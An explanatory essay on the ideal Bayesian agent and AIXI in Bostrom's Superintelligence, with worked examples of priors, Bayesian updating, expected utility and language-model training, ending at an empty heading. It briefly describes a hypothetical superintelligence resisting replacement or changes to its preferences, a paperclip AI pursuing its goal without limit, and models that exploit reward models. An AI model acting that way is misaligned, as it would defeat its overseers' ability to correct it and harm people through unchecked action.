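# The ideal Bayesian agent and AIXI in Bostrom's Superintelligence, and how well they describe trained AI systems

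## What kind of book is Superintelligence, and what has been built since?

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what would happen once machines surpass humans in general intelligence. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford when Oxford University Press published it, and he directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024 (press page, *Media resources and contact information*). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in practically every domain of interest (ch. 2, p. 22). A chess program doesn't meet this definition, however well it plays, because it can only play chess.

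Bostrom writes in the preface that humans owe their position on the planet to somewhat better brains, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Our fate might depend in the same way on machines with better brains than ours. We have the advantage of building the machines, and could in principle build one that protects human values. Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the difficulty of controlling what such a machine would do. He suspects we will get only one attempt at solving it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop us from replacing it or changing its preferences (p. vii).

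Bostrom does not forecast an imminent breakthrough. Chapter 1 reports four small surveys of experts, whose combined median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. "Human-level" meant able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought the medians gave too little probability to later dates (pp. 19–20). Most of the book is about what happens after machines reach human level. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage writes that it follows its subtitle, covering the routes by which superintelligence might arrive, then the case that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, then possible ways of making the development safe.

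Bostrom says that he wrote for an earlier version of himself and admits that this could mean a narrow readership, but he expected people without mathematical training to be able to follow the book. He says they can get the main point of a technical passage from the explanation around it and find more detail in the endnotes (p. viii). Thirteen boxes separate technical or digressive material from the main text. The first describes the ideally intelligent agent in ordinary prose (pp. 10–11), and the formulas are in the endnotes (pp. 262–263). Bostrom also warns in the preface, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" (p. viii).

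The book is a work of philosophy and contains no experiments. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, said his contribution lay less in original ideas than in applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of thought from the margins of academia. The blog post *review of superintelligence* (2016) observed that the public largely saw the book as being about machine learning, whatever Bostrom had intended, and quoted a philosopher as an unquestioned authority on the subject. Brundage complained that newspaper articles kept "debunking" Bostrom by listing what the AI of the day could not do, although Bostrom's claim was that the safety problem is hard enough to deserve work decades in advance. The book's central arguments do not depend on any particular machine of 2014, so how well they describe later machines is an open question.

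### Machine learning in 2014

In Chapter 1, Bostrom presents the history of AI up to about 2013 as a move away from handwritten rules. The expert systems of the 1980s drew simple inferences from facts that programmers had collected from human experts and coded in a formal language. Small systems brought little benefit, large ones were expensive to build and keep up to date, and the boom was over by the end of the decade (p. 7). Neural networks and genetic algorithms revived the field in the 1990s. A neural network could learn from examples to distinguish the sonar signals of submarines, mines and sea life more accurately than human experts, without anyone having to work out definitions of the categories first (p. 8). Genetic algorithms randomly vary a population of candidate solutions and discard the worse ones over thousands of generations. Bostrom treats both methods, along with the many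 others in machine learning, as approximations to a single mathematical ideal, each with its own trade-offs (p. 9). He adds in an endnote that for many applications, the learning in a neural network differs little from linear regression, a technique from the early 1800s (p. 262).

Parts of the book have aged better than one might expect. Bostrom held that any generally intelligent system would need a capacity to learn as part of its core design, an idea he traced to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a "child machine" and educate it (p. 23). He described machine translation programs that inferred statistical patterns from large bilingual collections of text, and whose programmers did not need to speak either language (p. 15). This approach is close to what came next. Progress in Go was faster than he expected. He thought programs might beat the human world champion in about a decade (p.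 13), but AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined neural networks with search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Bostrom also thought it likely that someone could in principle code a self-improving "seed AI" on an ordinary personal computer, though he considered it unlikely that anyone would soon have the necessary insight (p. 36). The systems that now dominate the field came instead from applying very large amounts of computation to very large amounts of text.

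Bostrom reports the common view that understanding natural language as well as a human adult is an "AI-complete" problem, meaning that it is about as hard as building general human-level intelligence (p. 14). On that view, fluent language would arrive together with other human-level abilities, or very shortly before them. Developers have since started with text prediction and found that a wide range of other abilities came with it.

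### How a language model is made

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and produces actions that can affect what it observes next. A clear example from the book's table of game-playing programs is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerry Tesauro built in 1992 (p. 12). It observes the position on the board and the roll of the dice, and its actions are moves. An agent doesn't have to be conscious, and a thermostat also meets the definition.

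A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, which may encode a board position or a piece of text. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next. Current networks have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have trillions. Programmers don't choose these values, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the network will do.

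The weights get their values from training. Developers pick a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the network's output is bad and small when it is good. They then repeat one operation, gradient descent, which finds whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. For example, suppose a network has a single weight and its loss is (w − 3)². At w = 1 the loss is 4 and its slope is −4, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Further steps bring w closer to 3. The principle is the same with billions of weights, and the backpropagation algorithm, which the book credits with the renaissance of neural networks (p. 8), computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers.

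A language model is a network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A company that wants a model to answer quiz questions begins by collecting a vast amount of text from websites and books, and trains a network to predict each token from the ones before it. This stage is called pretraining. Suppose the text includes the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and after "is" the network gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 and "Canberra" 0.3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that "Canberra" becomes somewhat more probable in that position. If its probability rose to 0.6, the loss would fall to about 0.5. Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood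 estimation, and Bostrom says that many neural networks perform it (p. 9). Since he wrote, the scale has grown, and networks are now trained to predict nearly everything people write down.

The company does not yet have what it wanted, because its model predicts text, and on many web pages the most likely thing to follow "What is the capital of Australia?" is another quiz question. To produce text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Whether this already amounts to an agent depends partly on how one describes it. One can treat the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. This description is more natural when the output has effects that come back as input, for example when the tokens form a search command and the results appear in the text.

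The company then uses reinforcement learning to train the model on graded answers. An agent tries out actions and receives a number called the reward for them, and a training procedure changes the agent so that actions that brought high reward become more likely. Bostrom notes that psychological theories of how animals learn partly inspired the method (p. 28). TD-Gammon learned this way by playing against itself repeatedly, with a reward that depended on who won. For the quiz model, a simple program checks each answer against a key and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model responds to the question about Australia four times, twice with Canberra, once with Sydney, and once with a list of further questions. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5. A common form of the procedure subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves +0.5 for the two right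 answers and −0.5 for the others. It then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable and the others less so, each in proportion to its score. After training on many thousands of questions, the model gives answers instead of listing more questions, and most of its answers are correct.

Questions about capitals and much of mathematics have an answer key, and a programmer can test code by running it, but there is no such check for a tactful letter or a clear explanation. The company can instead show people two answers to the same request and ask which they prefer. It then trains a second network, called a reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which one people will choose. In the usual formula, an answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of the time. The reward model's scores then replace the answer key.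 Another language model can also compare the answers, guided by written principles, which costs far less than paying people. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had after pretraining, because a network trained for a high score without this penalty tends to find answers that the reward model rates highly and people do not.

The training procedure uses the reward to decide how to change the weights. The quiz model does not receive its grade as part of its text. When training ends, the company typically freezes the weights and lets customers use the model, and nothing grades its answers unless someone sets up a new round of training. After training, the model's behavior depends on the weights that training produced and the text it receives.

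By contrast, the designer of the agent in the book's first box states what the agent should want, as a utility function, and the agent works out what to do about it. The same is true of AIXI, the mathematical version of such an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. The company in the example did write down a loss for predicting text and a rule for grading answers, but these functions belong to the process that made the model and need not appear anywhere inside it. Nobody wrote a line specifying what the finished model should want, and it may be wrong to say that it wants anything. Can an ideal with a stated utility function describe systems made this way?

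## How does the book define an ideally intelligent agent?

Bostrom describes the ideal in Box 1, "An optimal Bayesian agent" (pp. 10–11). The agent amounts to a large collection of numbers and two rules for using them. The learning rule determines how the agent's probabilities change when it observes something, and the decision rule determines which action it takes, given those probabilities and its preferences. The agent is called "Bayesian" because its learning rule comes from Thomas Bayes's theorem.

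### Possible worlds and the prior

A possible world is one way the world could turn out to be, specified in every detail, past and future. The agent begins with a prior, which gives every possible world a probability before the agent has observed anything. "It will rain in Oxford tomorrow" is true in a vast number of possible worlds that differ in other respects, so the agent finds its probability by adding up the probabilities of all those worlds.

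The agent can't predict what will happen next from observations alone, because many possible worlds match everything it has seen so far but differ in what follows. For example, the sun has risen every morning both in worlds where it rises tomorrow and in worlds where it doesn't. The agent therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some worlds over others before it sees any evidence. Bostrom's agent favors simple worlds, and its programmers can also build background knowledge into the prior.

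One way to measure simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a complete description of the world. An endnote gives the definition (ch. 1, n. 30, pp. 262–263):

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is a string of symbols that describes a world, p is a program and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and U(p) = x means that p outputs x when it runs on U. The formula gives the length of the shortest such program. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since hardly any such record has a pattern that would let a shorter program print it. Even a universe full of stars can be simple by this measure if it follows from a few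 laws and a simple starting state.

The same endnote turns program lengths into probabilities. It defines the "Solomonoff" probability of x, which takes its name from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all the minimal programs p for which U outputs a string starting with x. "Minimal" keeps out programs that merely add idle bits to the end of a shorter one. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution, so if a 3-bit program and a 5-bit program both produce x, they contribute 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32. A program counts even if it goes on printing after x, which makes M useful for prediction. One can let x be everything observed so far and compare the ways in which it might continue. AIXI uses a related sum over whole environments.

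For example, suppose a light shows green or red once a minute, and the agent considers only three worlds. The light is always green in world A, alternates between green and red in world B, and is green twice and then always red in world C. Suppose the shortest programs for these patterns are 3, 4 and 5 bits long. (Real programs would be longer.) The weights are then 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which add up to 7/32. Dividing each weight by this total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

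| World | Lights | Shortest program | Prior | After two greens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always green | 3 bits | 4/7 | 4/5 |
| B | green, red, green, red, and so on | 4 bits | 2/7 | 0 |
| C | green, green, then always red | 5 bits | 1/7 | 1/5 |

### How the agent learns

When the agent observes something, it sets the probability of every world that conflicts with the observation to zero. It then scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds so they add up to 1 again. This is called conditionalization, and the resulting probabilities are the posterior, which the agent can use as its prior for the next observation. In the example, a first green light changes nothing because all three worlds begin with green. A second green light rules out world B. Worlds A and C together held 5/7 of the probability, so dividing each world's probability by 5/7 gives A a posterior of 4/5 and C a posterior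 of 1/5.

Bostrom writes the rule as Bayes' theorem (n. 31, p. 263):

P_posterior(w) = P_prior(w | E) = P_prior(E | w) · P_prior(w) / P_prior(E)

In this formula, w is a possible world, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". P_prior(E | w) is the probability of the evidence in world w. A possible world specifies every fact, including whether E occurs, so this probability can only be 1 or 0. This is why Bostrom can describe learning in the box as eliminating worlds. P_prior(E) is the total prior probability of the worlds in which E occurs. For world A, the calculation is 1 × 4/7 ÷ 5/7 = 4/5. For world B, the first factor is 0, so the result is 0.

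The box also illustrates this process with a large sheet of paper covered in an even layer of sand. Each possible world has its own area on the sheet, with larger areas for simpler worlds, and the amount of sand on an area represents the probability of its world. When an observation rules out a world, one moves its sand to the remaining areas and spreads it evenly over them (p. 10). In the example, 7 grams of sand would start as 4 grams on A, 2 on B and 1 on C. After the second green light, the 2 grams from B go to A and C in proportion to their areas, leaving 5.6 grams on A and 1.4 on C. The total is still 7 grams, and A, the simpler of the two remaining worlds, still has four times as much sand as C.

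The choice of prior affects what the agent concludes. An agent that began with a probability of 1/3 for each world would give A only 1/2 after two green lights. A third green light would make both agents certain of A, though. Bostrom similarly thinks that a wide range of priors would lead a superintelligence to very similar posteriors once it had a realistic amount of data (p. 227).

This doesn't help with a world whose prior is zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose prior rules out an infinite universe. It would reject every cosmological theory that implied one, however much astronomical evidence it gathered. He adds that many priors in the literature, including the one based on Kolmogorov complexity, give zero probability to a universe that no computer program could generate (pp. 224–225). If the three-world agent saw three green lights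 and then a red one, P_prior(E) would be zero, and Bayes' theorem would require it to divide by zero.

### How the agent chooses

An agent that only learned would have accurate beliefs and no reason to do anything. Bostrom therefore gives it a utility function, which assigns each possible world a number for how desirable that world is according to the agent's basic preferences. The definition doesn't restrict what these preferences are, and the book leaves the problem of supplying good ones to later chapters. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility (n. 33, p. 263):

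EU(a) = Σ U(w) · P(w | a)

Here a is an action, and the sum runs over all worlds w in the set W of possible worlds. U is now the utility function, not the machine U in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. P(w | a) is the probability of world w given that the agent takes action a. The agent finds this probability by updating its current probabilities as if it had just observed itself taking the action. If several actions tie for the highest expected utility, the agent picks one at random (n. 32).

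Suppose after two green lights someone offers the agent a bet on the third. The agent wins 10 if the light is green and loses 30 if it is red, and its utility function counts only winnings. The expected utility of betting is 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 30 = 8 − 6 = 2. The expected utility of declining is 0, so the agent bets. Strictly speaking, each world should come in two versions, one in which the agent bets and one in which it doesn't, because a complete description of a world includes what the agent does.

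The learning rule sets the agent's beliefs, and the decision rule combines them with the stakes to choose an action, so changing either the beliefs or the stakes can change the choice. With the same stakes, the agent would have refused to bet on the second light after seeing only one green, because world B still had a probability of 2/7 and the expected utility was 5/7 × 10 − 2/7 × 30, or about −1.4. If it had seen two greens but would lose 50 instead of 30 on a red third light, its beliefs would be the same as when it accepted the bet, but the expected utility would be −2 and it would decline.

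The decision rule also covers gathering information. If the agent could look at the third light before deciding, it would bet if the light was green and decline if it was red. It expects a green light with probability 4/5, so deciding after looking has an expected value of 8, compared with 2 for betting blind. It would therefore pay up to 6 to look first. The definition needs no separate instinct for curiosity or caution, as long as looking is one of the agent's available actions.

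The expression P(w | a) treats the agent's own action as evidence about which world is actual, an approach called evidential decision theory. Suppose people who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who don't. An agent that knew nothing else about its health would assign a higher probability to being ill if it made an appointment, and could count this against going, even though staying at home wouldn't make it healthier. Causal decision theory avoids this result by counting only what the action would cause. Bostrom doesn't discuss the difference in the box, but in Chapter 13 he lists the choice of decision theory as a separate part of an AI's design (pp. 222–223). He thinks mistakes in the decision theory carry a larger risk of irrecoverable error than mistakes in the prior, because an AI with a sufficiently wrong decision theory may see no reason to change it (p. 227).

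### Why nobody can build the agent

Together, the two rules form what Bostrom calls an optimality notion, a definition of the best possible agent that can serve as a standard even if no such agent can exist. To show why this agent can't exist, he considers only the possible worlds that contain nothing but one computer screen in infinite empty space. The screen is 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels high, and each pixel is permanently on or permanently off. That allows 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible worlds, which is more than the number of computations he expects ever to take place in the observable universe (p. 11). No machine could list all these worlds, let alone give each one a probability and a utility, and they are a tiny fraction of all possible worlds.

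Faster hardware makes almost no difference. Each additional pixel doubles the number of worlds, so a computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more pixels in the same time. The box doesn't mention that even a computer with unlimited time couldn't work out the simplicity prior exactly, because mathematicians have proved that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

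Some difficulties arise before the agent calculates anything. One is deciding what counts as a possible action, a detail that the box leaves out and an endnote to Chapter 12 discusses (n. 19, pp. 292–293). The set of possible actions might contain only basic motor commands, such as sending an electric pulse down a certain wire, or larger units, such as keeping a camera pointed at a face. Internal steps also matter, since what an agent writes to its memory can affect what it does later. But calculating an action's expected utility takes many such steps, and if the agent had to evaluate each one as an action before taking it, it would never get started. Bostrom concludes that a real system would need some rougher process to select a few actions worth evaluating.

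It is also hard to decide which possible worlds the agent should consider. A nineteenth-century scientist who based the set on the physics of the time would probably have left out curved spacetime and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory. Bostrom suspects that we are equally unaware of some possibilities today. Using a larger set creates a mathematical problem, because it is hard to assign probabilities over very large infinite sets. Ideally, he would like an AI that could add new kinds of possibility for the same reasons that would persuade us, but he doesn't know how to build one.

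Bostrom gives two reasons to keep the ideal despite its many problems. It provides a standard for judging methods that fall short of it, and one can sometimes work out what an optimal agent would do in a special case without being able to build the agent (p. 11). The bet on the green light is such a case. It has only three worlds and two actions, so anyone can compute the best choice exactly and check whether a method that needs less computation finds it.

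### Artificial intelligence as a search for shortcuts

Bostrom writes that one can view artificial intelligence as "a quest to find shortcuts" (p. 9). A shortcut gives up some of the ideal agent's accuracy or generality so that a real computer can carry it out, but keeps enough of both to perform well in the domain that matters.

His main example is the Bayesian network, a diagram that records which facts depend directly on which others. If a medical program deals with 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient, a full table would need a probability for each of over a million combinations of answers. But if every fact depends directly on at most two others, the program needs at most four numbers per fact, or 80 in total, to calculate the probability of any combination. The results are as accurate as the full table if the facts really have this structure, but wrong if the network leaves out connections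 that exist.

Bostrom also mentions Monte Carlo methods, which replace a sum over all worlds with an average over a random sample. In the light example, a program could draw 1,000 worlds according to the posterior and average the winnings from the bet. This average would typically be within about 0.5 of the correct value, 2. With only 100 draws, the typical error would be about 1.6, and the program would sometimes decline a bet it should take. Because many fields face the same problem of Bayesian inference, an improvement in these methods can help computer vision, robotics and computational genetics at once (p. 9).

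Bostrom treats neural networks as one type of statistical estimator among several. He compares those that perform maximum likelihood estimation, as a language model does in pretraining, with decision trees, support vector machines and other ways of learning categories from examples. The methods differ in how much time and memory they use, what inductive biases they have, and how easily a person can understand their inner workings (p. 9).

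Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the hypothesis that makes the data most probable and ignores the prior. After two green lights, it can't choose between A and C, because both worlds make two greens certain. A common variant uses the prior and selects the single most probable world. Here it would choose A and act as if A were certain. At the original stakes this does no harm, since betting is the right decision anyway. But if a red light meant losing 50, the variant would still bet, because it ignores the 1/5 chance that brings the bet's expected utility down to −2 under the full posterior.

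The idea of shortcuts gives us a common way to compare very different techniques, but it does little to help us predict which will succeed. Any method that makes good predictions will agree with the ideal agent to some extent in the cases where it works, so almost any success in AI can count as the discovery of a shortcut. The ideal would have given an engineer in 2014 little reason to expect more from larger neural networks than from better Bayesian networks.

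### What the ideal explains about intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at "prediction, planning, and means–ends reasoning in general" (p. 107). The definition of the ideal agent gives prediction and planning exact meanings. Predicting well means applying the learning rule to the available evidence, and planning well means choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Two equally intelligent agents can still act differently on the same evidence, because they may have different priors, like the agents that gave world A probabilities of 4/5 and 1/2, or want different things.

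The ideal agent isn't all-knowing, however. It makes the best use of the evidence it has, but that evidence may not help much. When betting on a fair roulette wheel, for example, with no information about the ball or the wheel's speed, it can do no better than anyone else.

A larger gap is that the definition ignores the computation that reasoning requires. Two chess programs can both contain the complete rules yet differ greatly in strength. The rules determine the result of perfect play from any position, so an ideal agent would know it without searching. The stronger program is better because it uses its limited computation on promising moves and judges positions more accurately when it has to stop searching, not because it has more evidence about chess. The definition in the box doesn't represent either skill. Similarly, the billionth digit of pi is the same in every possible world, so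 the ideal agent gives the right digit a probability of 1 from the start. A real machine has to calculate the digit and may reasonably be unsure until it has finished.

Bostrom therefore leaves almost entirely open how to find good approximations. He acknowledges this in Chapter 12, where he writes that an agent's approximation to the ideal might improve as it becomes more intelligent. He also says that building a machine able to estimate expected utilities well is another AI-complete problem (p. 186). Box 1 defines success at that task but gives no method for achieving it.

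### Lawrence's objection

In his 2016 review, machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence objected to how the book uses this ideal. He argued that a "Bayesian rational agent" is a specific technical idea, and that applying it to machines in general makes loose arguments look mathematically supported. He thought this would make the book seem more plausible to lay readers and less credible to experts. He also complained that Bostrom never defines intelligence and hardly uses uncertainty, although handling it well is central to any intelligent system.

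Lawrence's example comes from the book's discussion of paperclips (pp. 123–124). An AI has the goal of making at least one million paperclips, and its sensors indicate that it has succeeded. Bostrom argues that a "sensible Bayesian agent" would never give exactly zero probability to having failed, since its sensors or memory might be wrong, so it would keep making paperclips to reduce that probability. Lawrence traced the reasoning to Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice never to give a possibility a prior probability of zero, and said that the book misapplies it. In his view, the intelligent response to uncertainty is to hold back and avoid wasting energy. He cited the ancient Greek sceptics, who recommended suspending judgment, and the mathematics of control under uncertainty, in which waiting for more data is often the best policy.

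Parts of this criticism are easy to answer. The book defines intelligence informally, and Box 1 and its endnotes define the Bayesian agent precisely. Cromwell's rule also extends to the posterior in this case. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of failure is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the sensors would report success after a failure. If neither is zero, the posterior can't be zero.

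The ideal agent waits whenever waiting has a higher expected utility, so it would look at the third light before betting. Lawrence wrote that the right moment to act depends on the downsides of acting and of being wrong. The paperclip AI's utility function includes no penalty for acting. Suppose a world with at least a million paperclips has a utility of 1, every other world has a utility of 0, and another batch would reduce the probability of failure from one in a trillion to one in ten trillion. The batch then raises expected utility by 0.0000000000009, and the AI makes it because nothing counts against it. If the utility function subtracted a billionth of a unit for each batch, the AI would stop. Bostrom similarly says that the AI might stop if its goal penalized plans with excessively wide-ranging effects (p. 123). Lawrence defines intelligence as the use of information to make decisions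 that save energy in pursuit of a task, so his definition already counts energy use against an action. On this point, Lawrence and Bostrom disagree more about the machine's goal than about how it reasons.

Lawrence's complaint about applying a technical idea too generally is harder to dismiss. The argument about paperclips depends on the AI paying attention to differences of less than one part in a trillion, as the ideal agent would. A real machine would rely on shortcuts, and ignoring small probabilities is an obvious one. Most computers store numbers in a 64-bit format that can't distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1. An AI that used this format for its probability of success would eventually round it to exactly 1, see no benefit in another paperclip, and stop if it had even a slight reason not to make one. If it stored the probability of failure instead, it would keep the 10⁻¹⁷ and might carry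 on. We can't tell from the ideal agent's behavior alone which of these a real machine would do.

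## What is AIXI, and is it the same agent?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and acts to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and developed the theory in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The name combines AI with ξ, the Greek letter xi, which stands for the agent's prior. Like the agent in Box 1, AIXI learns by Bayes' theorem, gives simple hypotheses more weight, maximizes an expected value, and is impossible to build. The two agents differ in what they value, how they plan, and what they infer from their own actions.

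In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) offers AIXI, an agent that no computer could run, as a candidate definition of the AI problem. He wanted such a definition because some problems, such as driving a car or surviving in the wild, are hard even to state precisely. Unlimited computing power would therefore not make them trivial, as it would perfect chess.

### Solomonoff's theory of prediction

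AIXI grew out of a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and extended in 1978. The theory addresses how to predict the next symbol in a sequence without knowing what process produces it. In his lecture slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter describes Solomonoff's solution as a combination of four older ideas. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Ockham advised preferring the simplest. Bayes' theorem updates the theories' probabilities, and Turing's universal machine provides a way to measure their simplicity.

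The result is the formula M(x) from Bostrom's endnote. If a universal machine runs a program generated by fair coin flips, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. The formula weights each program by the probability that the coin flips produce it.

This method makes few mistakes. Suppose a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The predictor then gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100). Each time it gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, its probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half, which can happen at most 100 times. Someone who always bet on the bit with the higher predicted probability would therefore lose at most 100 bets, however long the sequence ran. Hutter also reports Solomonoff's result that, for random sequences, the predictor's probabilities approach the true probabilities if a program could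 compute them.

Good predictions are enough to choose well when decisions don't affect what happens next. In an example from Hutter's slides, carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while wearing sunglasses has a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of rain is above 1/8, and neither choice changes tomorrow's weather. But in chess, the move that wins the most material now can lose the game ten moves later. Hutter extended Solomonoff's prior to cases like chess, where the agent's actions affect what it observes afterwards.

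### The equation

At each time step k, the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept xₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. The last step is m.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs. Each program q takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a percept after each one, so it is a complete rule for how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do. Before any observations, AIXI gives q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. This is the Solomonoff prior over environments. Hutter first writes down the best action for an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment, which is ordinary decision theory, and then puts this prior in their place. AIXI's action at step k is

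arg max_aₖ Σ_xₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_xₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_xₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum includes only the programs that output x₁ … xₘ when they receive the actions a₁ … aₘ. Here max_aₘ means the largest value that any choice of aₘ can give, and arg max_aₖ means the action aₖ that gives the largest value. Σ_xₖ adds up over all the percepts that might come at step k.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. A complete history joins what has happened so far to one possible future. For each such history, AIXI finds every program that would output exactly its percepts in response to its actions, and adds up the weights of these programs. Any program that doesn't reproduce the past percepts is left out of the sum. This is the same elimination of hypotheses as in Box 1, but the equation doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, because dividing every action's score by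 the same number wouldn't change which score is highest.

AIXI then multiplies the weight of this history by the total reward from step k to the end. The total excludes earlier rewards because no action can change them.

AIXI combines the possible futures by working backwards from the last step. For each possible last action, it calculates the expected total reward by summing over the percepts that could follow, and it keeps the highest result. It then does the same for the step before, and so on back to the present. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, except that it assumes its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, while AIXI averages over the possible replies according to their weights.

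Because each maximum comes after the sum over the previous percept, AIXI can see that percept before it chooses the next action. If all the maxima came first, AIXI would have to choose its whole sequence of actions in advance.

### Exploring with two buttons

Suppose AIXI faces a machine with two buttons, and only two programs fit everything it has seen so far. In environment 1, the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and the right button gives 0. In environment 2, the left button gives 0.5 and the right button gives 1. The program for environment 2 is one bit longer, so it has half the weight. Environment 1 therefore has probability 2/3 and environment 2 has probability 1/3.

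With one step remaining, the left button is worth 0.5 and the right button is worth 1/3 × 1, or about 0.33, so AIXI presses left.

With two steps left, if AIXI presses the right button, it also learns from the payout which environment it is in. If the button pays nothing, AIXI presses left next, for a total of 0.5. If it pays 1, AIXI presses it again, for a total of 2. The expected total is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. Pressing left first pays 0.5 and reveals nothing, since the left button pays the same in both environments. AIXI then presses left again for a total of 1, so it is indifferent between the two buttons at the start.

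With three steps left, pressing right first leads to a total of 1 in environment 1 and 3 in environment 2. The expected total is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3, or about 1.67. Pressing left first gives 0.5 plus the two-step problem's value of 1, or 1.5, so AIXI now presses right.

| Steps left | Expected total if it presses left first | Expected total if it presses right first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
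| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 6.17 | 6.33 |

If AIXI had to choose all three presses in advance, it would never press the right button, because each press of it would yield an average reward of only 0.33. The button is worth trying only because AIXI can stop pressing it if it gives no reward.

Like the agent in Box 1, AIXI explores without any separate reward for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, contrasts this with methods that give an agent a bonus for any new or unpredictable observation. A third button that lit up a random pattern and gave no reward would keep attracting an agent with such a bonus. AIXI would have no reason to press it unless some of its remaining programs connected the patterns to later rewards. AIXI also stops exploring once it is sure enough of its environment.

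The prior determines how many steps AIXI must have left before it will explore. If environment 2 has probability p and m steps remain, AIXI tries the right button when m + 1 is greater than 1/p. If the second program were three bits longer than the first instead of one, p would be 1/9 and AIXI would need at least nine steps. The choice of m matters a great deal, because an agent that looked only one step ahead each time would press left forever, even if it ran for a million steps.

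### Attempts to compute it

Nobody can run AIXI, even with unlimited time. Finding the programs that fit a history requires knowing what each program would output, and some programs run for a very long time before they output anything. No general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the next percept. Running more programs for longer can get closer and closer to AIXI's choice, but there is no general way to know when to stop.

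Hutter therefore defined a version called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t units of time per step. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will obtain. AIXItl first searches for mathematical proofs that a program never overestimates its reward, so that it doesn't follow a bad program because of an inflated estimate. At each step it runs all the programs that pass this test and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

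AIXItl is computable, but each step takes time proportional to t·2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 typed characters, 2^l is roughly 10³⁰¹. Bostrom mentions AIXItl in an endnote to Chapter 10 (n. 21, p. 286), where he writes that existing algorithms could probably produce general superintelligence if they had a finite but physically implausible amount of computing power, and that another hundred years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, would not be enough. If computer power doubled every two years, it would grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰ in a century. AIXItl could then handle programs only 50 bits longer, or about six characters.

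In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published a more practical approximation. It replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models that predict the next percept from recent history, and it samples possible futures at random instead of examining all of them. Hutter's slides chart its results on seven small problems, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man, over up to a million steps of experience. The same agent learned all of them without built-in knowledge of the rules. But few of today's systems descend from this work. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, acknowledge that his theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

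### How AIXI differs from the agent in Box 1

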